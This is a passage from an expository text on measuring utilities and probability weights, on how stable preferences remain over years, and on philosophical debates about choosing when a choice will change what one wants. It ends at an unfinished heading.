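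The method also has drawbacks. People have to compare two gambles, and the analyst needs one more answer than with the older questions to find the same number of utilities. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so errors build up. If the errors are independent and similar in size, the ninth answer will be off by about three times as much as the first. The analyst also can't fix the top of the range in advance, and four people in the first experiment had to be left out of the analysis because no lifespan was long enough to answer the last question.

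The analyst can check the woman's answers with a second pair of side prizes. Suppose she finds "£350 on heads, £20 on tails" as good as "£200 on heads, £125 on tails". Raising the tails prize from £20 to £125 then makes up for moving down one step on her scale for heads. She should also find "£550, £20" as good as "£350, £125", and "£800, £20" as good as "£550, £125". If she doesn't, the analyst can show her the conflict and ask which answer she wants to change.

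### Measuring the weights and correcting older answers

Once the analyst has the utilities, the weights are easy to find. Suppose the woman finds £550 as good as a gamble that pays £800 with probability 0.86 and £200 otherwise. Since £550 has a utility of 2/3 on her scale, she must be treating 0.86 as if it were 2/3.

In *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, Abdellaoui (2000) used this two-step method in an experiment with money, without assuming a formula for utility or for the probability weights. Utility was concave for gains and convex for losses. The weights were consistent with earlier estimates that had assumed a formula, and tended to be higher for losses than for gains. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt, L’Haridon and colleagues (2016) measured utility across gains and losses together. They found the same shapes whether or not people knew the probabilities,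 and people's trade-offs were consistent with each other, as the method requires.

Many analysts still prefer the older questions because they are simpler. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) kept those questions and corrected the answers, using published estimates of probability weighting and of how much more losses count than gains.

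In the earlier example, the woman's certainty equivalent gave £400 a utility of 0.5, and her probability equivalent gave it 0.6. The first correction replaces 0.5 with its weight, so the utility of £400 becomes 0.42.

The second correction assumes that she thinks of the £400 as already hers. If u is its utility, the gamble then offers her a gain of 1 − u or a loss of u. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and that the weighting curve for losses has a γ of 0.69. Her 0.6 chance of winning therefore gets a weight of 0.47, and her 0.4 chance of losing gets 0.39. When she is indifferent,

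0.47·(1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.39·u,

which makes u about 0.35.

Her two utilities for £400 are now 0.42 and 0.35. The gap has narrowed only slightly and has changed direction, perhaps because estimates for an average person don't fit her. The corrections did remove the discrepancy between the two methods in an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues. They recommend using corrected utilities when an analyst can't resolve the conflicts together with the person.

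The correction for losses is the more doubtful of the two. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* reports that when questions were framed as losses, most people in its sample subtracted the loss from the money they had started with and judged what was left. If the woman does the same, the second correction should adjust only for probability weighting, which gives £400 a utility of 0.47 instead of 0.35.

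### Answers that vary at random

Probability weighting pushes a person's answers in a predictable direction. People also give different answers when asked the same question again, for no obvious reason, as Mosteller and Nogee's players did. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people's risky choices are consistent about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

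A random-error model treats each choice as a comparison of expected utilities that a passing mood or lapse of attention can disturb. The person adds a random error to the expected utility of each option and picks the option with the higher total. With the usual assumption about the errors, called a Gumbel distribution, the chance that she picks A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)/σ)),

where V_A and V_B are the expected utilities and σ measures the typical size of the errors.

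The violinist's two auditions had expected utilities of 0.55 and 0.5. If σ is 0.05, she will pick the better one about 73 per cent of the time. If the gap were 0.2, she would pick it 98 per cent of the time. Mistakes are therefore most common when the options have similar expected utilities and choosing the worse one loses little.

The model lets an analyst use answers that no utility function fits exactly. Suppose the violinist chooses four times between the ordinary seat and a reference lottery.

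| Chance of the leader's chair | Her choice |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | Seat |
| 0.7 | Lottery |
| 0.8 | Seat |
| 0.9 | Lottery |

Her second choice implies that the seat has a utility below 0.7, and her third that it is above 0.8. The analyst can still find the utility that makes her four answers most likely, a method called maximum likelihood. The best estimate is 0.75, which gives these answers a probability of 6.6 per cent when σ is 0.05. A utility of 0.65 or 0.85 gives them a probability of only 2.5 per cent.

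Chen and Liu estimate a whole utility curve and the size of the errors at the same time. They don't assume a formula for the curve, but require it to rise, to be concave, and never to be steeper than a set limit. These requirements let a computer solve the problem reliably. Chen and Liu also prove bounds on how far the estimate can be from the true curve after a given number of choices, if the lotteries meet certain conditions.

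Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated investor. Their estimates were better when they imposed the conditions on the curve than when they used the choices alone. But the conditions help only if they are true. Most of the Stanford students were risk-seeking for small gains, and a concave curve can't describe that behavior.

Collecting more answers reduces random error but doesn't correct for probability weighting. The model assumes that people use the stated probabilities, so if someone always treats 0.5 as 0.42, the estimate will converge on the wrong utility curve while appearing more precise with every answer. An analyst could avoid this by building the choices from trade-off questions, in which the probability weights cancel out.

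### Choosing the next question

People get tired of questions, so it helps to choose the most informative ones. A common approach is to keep track of all the utility functions that fit the answers so far, and pick a question that will rule out many of them whichever way the person answers.

In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) find the amount whose utility is most uncertain and offer the person a choice between that amount and a gamble. The gamble's chance of paying the top prize is halfway between the lowest and highest utilities the amount could have.

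Suppose prizes run from £0 to £1,000, and the analyst knows only that the woman's utility curve is concave and that no pound adds more than twice the average utility per pound. The amount with the widest range of possible utilities is then £500, whose utility could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The analyst therefore first asks whether she prefers £500 or a 0.75 chance of £1,000.

If she takes the £500, its utility is at least 0.75. The widest range is still at £500, from 0.75 to 1, and the next question raises the chance to 0.875. If she takes the gamble, the utility of £500 is at most 0.75. Because the curve is concave, this also limits the utilities of other amounts. The widest ranges are now at £333, whose utility could be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, and at £667, where the range is equally wide. The next question could be whether she prefers £333 or an even chance of £1,000.

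Chen and colleagues prove that, under moderate conditions, such questions eventually lead to the true function. In their simulated tests, the set of possible functions shrank much faster than with methods that choose some of the amounts at random. An analyst who stops asking early can use a function in the middle of those that remain, or choose the option that does best under the least favourable one. The second approach may be too cautious if many functions remain.

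The same idea works for outcomes with several parts. Suppose a woman assigns weights to salary, holidays and commute, and the weights add up to 1. Every possible set of weights is then a point in a triangle. She chooses between two jobs with the same commute, one with the best salary and the worst holidays, the other with the worst salary and the best holidays. If she picks the first, salary must have a greater weight than holidays, which rules out half the triangle.

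The established polyhedral method looks for questions that cut the remaining region roughly in half across its longest direction. Nobody had proved that the region would always shrink to a single point, and later cuts could add little if they were nearly parallel to earlier ones. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility Functions*, choose the cuts first and then design questions to match. They find the centre of the smallest circle around the region and make two cuts through that centre, at right angles to each other. The remaining piece fits into a circle at most 71 per cent as wide. After ten rounds, or twenty questions, the circle is at most about 1/32 of its original width. With more than three features, each round needs more questions.

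Wei and colleagues adapt the method to utility for money by treating the increases in utility between successive amounts as the unknown weights. In simulated tests on products with several features, it converged about as well as the established method. It also reduced uncertainty more steadily in an example about pricing wireless headsets.

Both ways of choosing questions use each answer to permanently rule out utility functions. If the true utility of £500 is 0.7 and the woman carelessly takes the £500 in the first question, the analyst will never recover the right function. Wei and colleagues state that they assume error-free answers.

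All three papers from 2026 assume that the person has one true utility function, and Chen and colleagues also assume that it stays the same throughout the questioning. A simulated person has such a function because the programmer supplied it. The tests therefore show how efficiently the methods find a fixed utility function, but give no evidence that real people have one.

### Separating utilities from cycles

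Sometimes a person's comparisons are circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) and remain so after the person reconsiders them. An analyst can still find the utilities that best fit the comparisons and measure how far the comparisons depart from them.

Suppose a man would pay £6 to have holiday A instead of B, £5 to have B instead of C, and £1 to have C instead of A. Swapping A for C, C for B, and B for A would cost him £12, an average of £4 a swap. Subtracting £4 from each payment leaves £2, £1 and −£3. These amounts are consistent, because they make A worth £2 more than B, B worth £1 more than C, and A worth £3 more than C.

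His comparisons separate into utilities of 3, 1 and 0, plus a cycle of £4 a swap. Mathematicians call this separation a Hodge decomposition, and it is the only one possible. If a person has compared every pair in a longer list, each option's utility is its average margin over all the options, counting defeats as negative and its margin over itself as zero.

The squares of the three payments add up to 62. The utility part accounts for 14 of this (4 + 1 + 9) and the cycle for the other 48. The utilities explain less than a quarter of the man's answers, so an analyst shouldn't rely on them much.

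For the coffee drinker who would pay a cent for each swap, the utility part is zero, so all three cups get the same utility and her preferences are entirely cyclic. A random-error model fitted to one choice from each pair would also make the cups equal. Another approach is to reverse as few of her comparisons as possible. This would keep two of her three preferences, but her answers give no basis for choosing which one to reverse. With a long list of options, finding the ranking that reverses the fewest comparisons can also take a computer impractically long.

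To detect cycles, the analyst has to ask more questions than a consistent person would need. The forum post *240 questions for your utility function* suggests comparing 16 basic values, such as health and self-expression, in pairs and giving a ratio for each pair. This produces 120 ratios. If the ratios were consistent, 15 would be enough to place all the values on one scale, so the other 105 can reveal cycles. The post also recommends asking about each pair twice, once with a gain in the first value at the expense of the second and once with the reverse, because the framing may affect the answer. This brings the total to 240 questions.

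### A procedure for a real decision

Suppose a carpenter has to choose between a contract paying £38,000 a year and working for himself. He thinks self-employment has a 75 per cent chance of bringing in £50,000 a year and a 25 per cent chance of £20,000. He could proceed as follows.

1. Describe each outcome in full. If self-employment means longer hours, he could subtract from its income the amount that would make up for them.

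2. Compare the outcomes in pairs, and record "equally good" and "can't say" as different answers. Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, separates the two because better information can turn an inability to compare into a preference. The carpenter should come back to those pairs when he knows more.

3. Ask trade-off questions over the whole range. Using a coin toss, with side incomes of £10,000 and £15,000, he starts at £20,000 and answers £28,000, £38,000, £50,000 and £65,000. The five incomes have utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

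4. Check the answers in two ways. First, he works down from £65,000, adjusting the lower income in each pair, and should arrive at £50,000, £38,000 and so on. Second, on another day he repeats the questions with side incomes of £9,000 and £15,000. The wider gap calls for longer steps, and he answers £30,000, £41,000, £54,000 and £69,000. If the two curves had clearly different shapes, he would look for the answer he wanted to change.

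5. Calculate the expected utilities. On the first scale, self-employment is worth 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, and the contract is worth 0.5. Self-employment is as good as a contract paying about £41,000. On the second scale the figure is about £41,200, so the differences between his answers don't matter here. He should work for himself.

6. Measure the weight he gives to the chance of success. He finds £41,400 as good as a 0.75 chance of £65,000 and otherwise £20,000. On the first scale £41,400 has a utility of 0.57, so he treats 0.75 as if it were 0.57. With that weight, self-employment is worth only 0.43, the same as a contract paying about £35,100. The second scale gives almost the same figure. He should take the contract.

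7. Decide which calculation to follow. If the carpenter concludes that he was misjudging a 75 per cent chance, he should use the stated figure and work for himself. If he still wants to be this cautious after seeing both results, Buchak's theory allows him to take the contract. More trade-off questions can't settle the matter, because they cancel out the weight he has to decide about.

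## How far preferences change over years

The carpenter answered questions about income on two days, but he may have to live with his decision for ten years, and his utilities may change in that time. Researchers have tested how long preferences last by questioning the same people again after months or years. Most of these studies track something simpler than a full utility function, such as how willing people are to take risks, how long they will wait for money, or which values they rank highest.

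### Noise or change

The usual measure of stability is the correlation between people's answers at two interviews. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the early answers don't help predict the later ones. A correlation of 0.5 over ten years may mean that people changed, or that their answers were noisy both times, like those of Mosteller and Nogee's players.

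To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know the reliability of the question, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people. They can estimate it by asking the same people again before their preferences have had time to change. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 7 to 14 days as the usual gap and 0.8 as a good correlation between the two sets of answers.

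If the reliability is 0.7, the two interviews will correlate at only 0.7 even when nobody has changed. The correction is

true stability = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability at the first interview × reliability at the second).

With a reliability of 0.7 both times, an observed correlation of 0.5 implies a true stability of 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71.

The difference matters for predictions about one person. If true stability is 0.71 and the scores follow a bell curve, a woman who is truly more willing to take risks than 84 per cent of people has about a 15 per cent chance of being below average in ten years. If true stability were 0.5, the chance would be about 28 per cent.

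Studies that interview the same people several times can also help distinguish noise from real change in preferences. Noise lowers the correlation between answers from two interviews by the same amount however far apart the interviews are, while gradual change lowers it more as the time between them grows.

Even a perfect correlation between earlier and later measurements doesn't show that preferences have stayed the same, because a change that everyone shares doesn't lower it. Suppose everyone's certainty equivalent for an even chance of £1,000 or nothing falls by £50 over ten years. The correlation is still 1, but every utility function measured at the start is now wrong.

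### Attitudes to risk

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin (*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, 2017). Some measures asked people to describe their own attitudes, and others asked how often they did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The rest were experimental tasks, mostly for real money, such as choosing between lotteries. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures.

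Two reviews cover longer periods. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) compared published correlations for lottery choices and for stated attitudes. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 358 measures from panels with a total of 579,114 people. It estimated reliability and change together, from how correlations fall as the time between interviews grows.

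| | Correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Correlation after five years (Mata and colleagues) | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attitudes | 0.68 | about 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Reported behaviour | 0.65 | not reviewed | 0.60 |
| Choices in experiments | 0.46 | about 0.2 | 0.25 |

Lottery choices look much less stable than stated attitudes, but most of the gap could be measurement noise, because dividing the five-year correlations by the reliabilities gives about 0.8 for both. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that the estimated pattern of change was similar for all three kinds of measure.

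But the figure of 0.8 for lottery choices is very uncertain. Their reliability is plausibly anywhere from 0.17 to 0.34, which would put the corrected stability between 0.59 and 1.18, even though no correlation can exceed 1. Frey and colleagues repeat the advice to use the correction only when reliability is at least 0.7, and neither the lottery choices nor the stated attitudes are that reliable here.

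An analyst can reduce noise by averaging several measures, if they all measure the same thing and their errors are unrelated. If each of seven such measures has a reliability of 0.25, their average has a reliability of 0.7. But when Frey and colleagues extracted what several lottery tasks had in common, the result was not much more stable than the separate tasks. Their general score for willingness to take risks was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months. That score came almost entirely from stated attitudes and reported behaviour.

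An analyst can't replace lottery questions with this steadier score, because it measures something else. In Frey and colleagues' study, stated attitudes and experimental choices had an average correlation of only 0.06. In Bagaïni and colleagues' review, the correlations between different kinds of measure were around 0.1 or lower, and poor reliability explained very little of the disagreement. Someone who calls herself adventurous will probably say the same in five years, but an analyst can infer almost nothing from that about whether her probability equivalent for a job is 0.6 or 0.8.

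Carefully designed choice tasks can give more stable results than average. In *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*, Wölbert and Riedl (2013) report that people's risk aversion and probability weighting were remarkably stable. The test-retest correlations for risk ranged from 0.36 to 0.68, but they retested only 53 Dutch students and waited only five to ten weeks to do so.

On average, people also describe themselves as less willing to take risks as they get older, though their order relative to others of the same age largely holds. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) also attributes changes to economic crises, natural disasters and passing states such as stress. She concludes that attitudes to risk are moderately stable, but not stable enough to support the standard economic assumption that they stay fixed. She proposes describing each person's attitude as a range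 around an average that can itself move slowly. On that view, an analyst who asks once gets one draw from the range.

### Patience, generosity and trust

Few studies have followed people's patience for more than a year. In one of the larger ones, Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger offered 250 low-income Americans real choices between earlier and later payments, and their measured patience had a correlation of 0.40 over two years. *Intertemporal stability of survey‐based measures of risk and time preferences* (Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos, 2021) reports on people questioned three times between 2013 and 2015. Survey measures of their patience and risk-taking were stable, but their impulsiveness was not.

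Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, followed villagers in Paraguay between 2002 and 2010. In 2007 and 2009 they asked the villagers how much money they would want in a month's time instead of 50,000 guaraníes today. The correlation between the two years' answers was 0.43 for the 49 people they could compare. The sample was so small that, after adjusting for income, age and other differences, they couldn't rule out that the correlation was due to chance.

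The same 49 people also answered questions about lotteries both times, and their first answers didn't correlate at all with their second. Many villagers seem to have misunderstood the questions. In 2009, 27 per cent of those surveyed preferred a guaranteed 50,000 guaraníes to an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000, although the lottery could not leave them worse off. Dropping these people didn't raise the correlation, but some of those who remained may also have misunderstood and picked the sensible answer by luck.

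Chuang and Schechter measured generosity by having people divide a sum of money between themselves and a random household that would never learn who had sent it. The amounts that the same 41 people sent in 2007 and 2009 had a correlation of −0.11. A study in Vietnam tracked 196 people's contributions to a shared fund over six years and found slightly higher correlations, between 0.12 and 0.28.

These games may measure what people have learned about the game as well as how generous they are. One man in Paraguay sent all his money to a partner in 2002 and got nothing back. When the researchers returned in 2007, he told Schechter he remembered this and had learned his lesson. People whose partners had returned more in 2002 generally gave more in 2007. But the researchers found no effect of the partners' returns on the gifts people made outside the experiment, so their concern for others had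 probably not changed. Stigler and Becker would call this the same taste with new information.

Survey questions about trust were steadier. The share of fellow villagers that people said they trusted had these correlations over time:

| Years between interviews | Correlation | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 49 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 119 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 123 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 39 |

If trust had been drifting steadily, the eight-year figure should have been the lowest. Chuang and Schechter suggest that most of the variation is measurement error rather than the effect of recent experience. But they had only 39 people at eight years, and trust is partly a belief about other people's honesty, which can change while preferences stay the same.

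### Personal values

Psychologists who study values ask about broad aims, such as security, achievement, power and caring for others. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 for 12 years and asked them seven times about nine such values.

The average correlation was 0.53 between successive interviews and 0.44 between the first and last. The first figure was almost the same whether the interviews were one year apart or three, so most of its shortfall from 1 is probably noise. If all of it is noise, the reliability is 0.53, and true stability over the 12 years is 0.44 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.83. If people did change a little between successive interviews, the reliability must be higher and the true stability lower.

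These correlations compare people with one another, but advice to one person depends on how she ranks her own aims. Leijen and colleagues therefore also correlated each person's 2008 ranking of the nine values with their 2020 ranking. The average correlation was 0.64 for Baby-boomers and 0.48 for Millennials, the youngest group. Even these figures overstate how stable a person's own ranking is, because most people put caring for others well above power, so two strangers' rankings would also tend to agree.

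The Millennials also changed in a common direction. Excitement and power became less important to them, while security, independence and concern for others became more important. The oldest generation's average values hardly changed.

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found a similar pattern in Germany. They followed 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years and used 26 years of data on 19,566 people from the general population. In both groups, values kept changing up to age 40. People came to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. An analyst who questions a 25-year-old should therefore expect more change than theorists did, since they had often assumed that values settle in early adulthood.

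### Wishes about life-sustaining treatment

Some preferences matter only later, when the person may be unable to express them. In an advance directive, a woman can state whether she would want resuscitation or tube feeding if she became too ill to decide. Her doctors may act on it years later, so it serves her only if her wishes have not changed.

A 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found 24 studies with usable figures on the stability of treatment preferences. In 17 of them, more than 70 per cent of preferences were the same at a later interview. Wishes to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to have it, and seriously ill patients were more consistent than healthier older people.

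Agreement of 70 per cent can be close to what chance would produce. If 80 per cent of people refuse a treatment at each interview, 68 per cent of answers will match even if each person's two answers are unrelated (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). The agreement rate shows how often a directive would have matched the later wish, but not how much of the match comes from lasting differences between people.

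Some of the changes are temporary. In a study published in 2006, Peter Ditto and colleagues interviewed older people every year and again soon after a hospital stay. People wanted less life-sustaining treatment just after leaving hospital than they had before, but several months later their wishes had mostly returned to where they started. A directive signed in the week after discharge could therefore record a passing mood, or it could record what the person had just learned about being very ill. The return to the earlier answer doesn't show which view was better informed.

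People often don't notice that their preferences have changed. In a study of 401 people over 65, published in 2008, Stefanie Sharman and colleagues asked about treatment wishes twice, a year apart, and the second time also asked people to recall their earlier answers. In about three quarters of the cases where a wish had changed, the person wrongly remembered having always held the new one. Asking patients to update an advance directive when their wishes change won't work well if they don't notice the change.

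### Do people foresee their own changes?

A person who could predict her later preferences might allow for them when answering an analyst's questions. In 2003 George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin argued that people usually foresee the direction of a change in their tastes but underestimate its size. They called this projection bias. In their formula, the utility a person predicts for something is

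(1 − α) × its utility in her future state + α × its utility in her present state.

α measures how far a person's current state biases her prediction of her future preferences, from 0 if she predicts correctly to 1 if she expects to feel exactly as she does now. Suppose a sandwich has a utility of 10 for a woman when she is hungry and 2 when she is full. She is full now and buying food for a time when she will be hungry. With an α of 0.5, she expects a utility of 6 and may buy too little.

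Loewenstein and his colleagues drew on an experiment that Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen published in 1998. Office workers in Amsterdam chose a snack that they would receive a week later, at a time of day when they would probably be hungry or full. Some were hungry when they chose, and others had just eaten. The table gives the share who picked an unhealthy snack.

| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
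|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

People clearly allowed for how hungry they would be when the snack arrived. But their hunger at the time of choosing also made a large difference, although it would be gone long before then. Present bias can't explain this, because every snack was a week away.

One reply is that hunger today might be reasonable evidence of hunger at another time. Orders for winter clothing are harder to explain this way. In a 2007 study of a company's catalogue sales, Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang found that people were about 4 per cent more likely to return cold-weather items if the day they ordered had been 30 degrees Fahrenheit colder. The buyers had apparently let the day's weather sway them too much. Still, a cold day might lead people to order in a hurry, and they could regret such purchases without having mispredicted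 their tastes.

The α that describes how well people predict what they will want when hungry or cold may not describe how well a woman of 30 predicts what she will want from work at 50. Everyone has felt hunger and cold come and go many times, but she has never been 50, so her prediction might be worse.

For a 2013 paper, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, what 30-year-olds predicted with what 40-year-olds remembered, since both described the years from 30 to 40. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger expected. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion.

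In a smaller study, some people said they would pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago within the next week.

A small predicted change isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a man rates the importance of achievement at 5 out of 10 and thinks that in ten years he will rate it at either 3 or 7, with equal probability. His best single forecast is 5, so a researcher who subtracts today's rating from the forecast will record no expected change, even though the man is sure his rating will change by two points. The illusion is real only if people also underestimate how far they might move in either direction.

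The study of concert tickets avoids this problem, because a buyer who thought her taste might change in either direction should offer less. But its choices were hypothetical, and a band that was popular ten years ago may have got worse since.

Another weakness is that most of the comparisons rely on memory. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their predictions of little future change could be right. Sharman's patients made the opposite error and remembered too little change. If people make the same error about their values and tastes, the illusion is larger than it looks. The Dutch panel avoids this problem by recording answers at the time, and it suggests that age matters, since people who expect their values to stay much the same are probably right at 70 but probably wrong at 20.

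### How much stability a decision needs

A person's broad values, such as how much weight they give family against status, seem stable enough after about age 40 to guide choices ten years ahead. Before then, they are a starting point that the analyst should check every few years. Stated attitudes to risk also last fairly well, but they are too vague to derive a utility function from. Choices between lotteries can be used to derive one, but the answers are so noisy that a single set can't safely guide later choices. Wishes about medical treatment are less reliable than broad values but more reliable than lottery answers, and a refusal is a safer guide than a request.

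Whether an answer is stable enough also depends on how much it would have to change to alter the decision. On the carpenter's first scale, the £38,000 contract has a utility of 0.5 and self-employment about 0.56, if he uses the stated probabilities. If the utility of £38,000 rose to 0.57 and nothing else changed, he would prefer the contract. Nothing in the long studies suggests that his utilities will stay that steady for ten years. If the contract paid only £28,000, he could choose self-employment with much more confidence, because the contract's utility would have to more than double, from 0.25, to change his decision.

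His certainty equivalent of £41,400, the answer that decided the calculation in favour of the contract, is also the least reliable kind of answer. If he had said anything above £46,000, even the calculation with his own weight would have favoured self-employment. Before committing for ten years, he should answer that question again on several days and use the average.

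## Choosing when the choice will change what one wants (1984 to now)

The carpenter's utilities may drift over ten years whichever job he takes. Other decisions change a person's preferences directly. Someone who has a child or joins the police may come to want different things as a result, so the utilities she gave beforehand may no longer match her preferences when she lives with the effects. Philosophers call the person at one time, with the utilities she has then, a self, so one person has several selves if her utilities change. An analyst advising her has to know which selves' utilities count.

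In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to lose his ideals as he ages. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to cancel it, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. In middle age he does beg her. Parfit also described someone who had always wanted to be a poet and then changed his mind. Few people think he must now write poems because he once wanted to, but if his past wishes don't bind him, it's hard to see why the young Russian's wishes should bind the older one.

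In the Russian's case, each self approves of its own plan, but in Krister Bykvist's marriage dilemma, first published in 2006, the person will regret whichever option he chooses. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) describes someone who, if he marries, will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that his own falls short, and wish he were single. If he stays single, his standards will be lower and he will wish he were married. In another of Bykvist's examples, a philosopher can either teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life he chooses. Asking either person what he would prefer afterwards therefore doesn't help him choose.

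### Experiences that nobody can judge in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). People can understand some experiences only by having them. Someone who has never eaten durian, a fruit that many people love and many detest, can't learn its taste from a description. Paul argued that becoming a parent is like this. If a woman can't know what being a parent is like, she can't know its utility for her, so she can't compare it with staying childless as expected utility theory requires.

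Several philosophers have replied that she can treat her own utility as one more uncertain fact, like the weather. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose 10 per cent of parents give parenthood a utility of 10, 60 per cent give it 3, and 30 per cent give it −12. If the woman has no reason to think she is unusual, its expected utility for her is

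0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

If staying childless is worth 0, she should stay childless, even though 70 per cent of parents are on the positive side.

Paul objected that someone who decides like this is alienated from her own choice, because she has replaced her own point of view with statistics about strangers. Paul would rather the woman ask how much she values discovering what parenthood is like. Pettigrew answers that the statistics are evidence about the woman's own utilities, so using them doesn't mean adopting other people's values. He also thinks Paul's question leaves out too much, because if the woman cares how parenthood feels, she can't make the decision easier by counting only the value of finding out.

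The philosopher Sarah Moss objects for another reason. She holds that rational decisions must rest on knowledge, and that a belief about probabilities may not amount to knowledge. For example, someone might believe that a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads because a usually reliable expert said so, when the expert had made up the number. The belief could be correct and reasonable without being knowledge. A survey of parents might give the woman only a similar kind of belief about herself. But if this requirement rules out deciding by statistics, it may also rule out many ordinary medical decisions, since patients often have no better evidence.

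The reply to Paul seems right about ignorance, but it leaves open whether the woman should use her present utilities or her future ones. Even if she knew for certain that parenthood is worth −5 to her now and would be worth 10 once she had a child, she would still have to decide which number to use.

### Following one self

She could use the utilities she has when she chooses. A defender of this view can say that those utilities already include whatever concern she has for her later selves. Pettigrew agrees that this would settle the matter if utilities only summarised choices. But he takes the mentalist view, on which utilities measure how strongly she wants things, and this leaves open how far her present wants should outweigh her later ones.

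Present tastes are clearly the wrong guide in some cases. Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli and saw no point in learning to like it, because then he would eat it. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension now for a theme park trip when he is ninety. He loves roller coasters today, but that is no reason to buy the trip if he won't enjoy it then.

Bykvist explains why other cases are harder. People hold some preferences only on the condition that they will still have them later. A man may want to be married only if he will still want it when he is. Ideals don't carry this condition, so someone who wants to be honest in ten years' time wants this even if he will by then have become dishonest and stopped caring about it. Erik's present self loses nothing if he later stops liking roller coasters, but the young Russian thinks his older self will be wrong about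 the land.

People also have preferences about their preferences. In an example of Pettigrew's, Giang values only serious things but wishes he enjoyed frivolity a little more. He could become more like his friend Gail, who does enjoy it, by spending time with her, and it seems sensible for him to do so. But these wishes can change along with the preferences they concern. A man who is glad not to want children may become a father and be equally glad to want them. And when someone's wants conflict with what he wishes he wanted, he could resolve the conflict by changing either the wants or the wish. Pettigrew sees no general reason to give the wish priority.

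The woman could instead judge each life by the preferences she would have while living it. One version adds up how well each moment satisfies what she wants at that moment. This fits Stigler and Becker's view, which they applied to music and heroin, that people's basic tastes stay the same while different things come to satisfy them. Pettigrew objects that adding up satisfaction this way makes it too easy to abandon one's values, since even a drastic change would be worth making for slightly more satisfaction.

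It also gives odd results for long projects. Pettigrew imagines a writer who, while working for years on a novel, wants above all to have finished one, but stops caring about this once the book is done. She never has what she wants at the time she wants it, yet writing the novel hardly seems irrational.

Bykvist's own theory avoids this problem by comparing whole lives. Each life is judged by how much the person would favour it if he led it. The marriage dilemma could look like this, with positive numbers for a life he favours, negative numbers for one he dislikes, and 0 for indifference.

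| | His view of single life | His view of married life |
|---|---|---|
| If he stays single | −2 | 0 |
| If he marries | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist counts only −2 and 6, the ratings the man gives to single life while single and to married life while married. Marriage is therefore better for him, even though he will wish he were single. Bykvist doesn't subtract anything for this regret, because the 6 is the man's rating of his married life as a whole, including the regret.

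To keep this theory, Bykvist has to give up the obvious-sounding principle that one life is better for someone than another if he would prefer it whichever of the two he led. Suppose the single man rated single life at 0 and marriage at −2, and the married man's ratings stayed the same. He would prefer single life in either case, but Bykvist would still recommend marriage, because the married man rates marriage at 6 and the single man rates single life at only 0.

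But the obvious principle has a serious fault. Suppose a woman could be a nurse, a lawyer or an actor, and would rank the three lives as follows.

| If she is | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse | Acting | Nursing | Law |
| A lawyer | Nursing | Law | Acting |
| An actor | Law | Acting | Nursing |

Whether she became a nurse or a lawyer, she would prefer nursing to law, so the principle implies that nursing is better for her than law. By the same reasoning, law is better for her than acting, and acting is better for her than nursing. These three results form a circle, although none of the rankings she would have in these lives is circular.

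Bykvist describes which life is better for a person, but a person may care about other things. The young Russian might accept that he would be happier as a contented landowner and still want the peasants to have the land.

### One true utility

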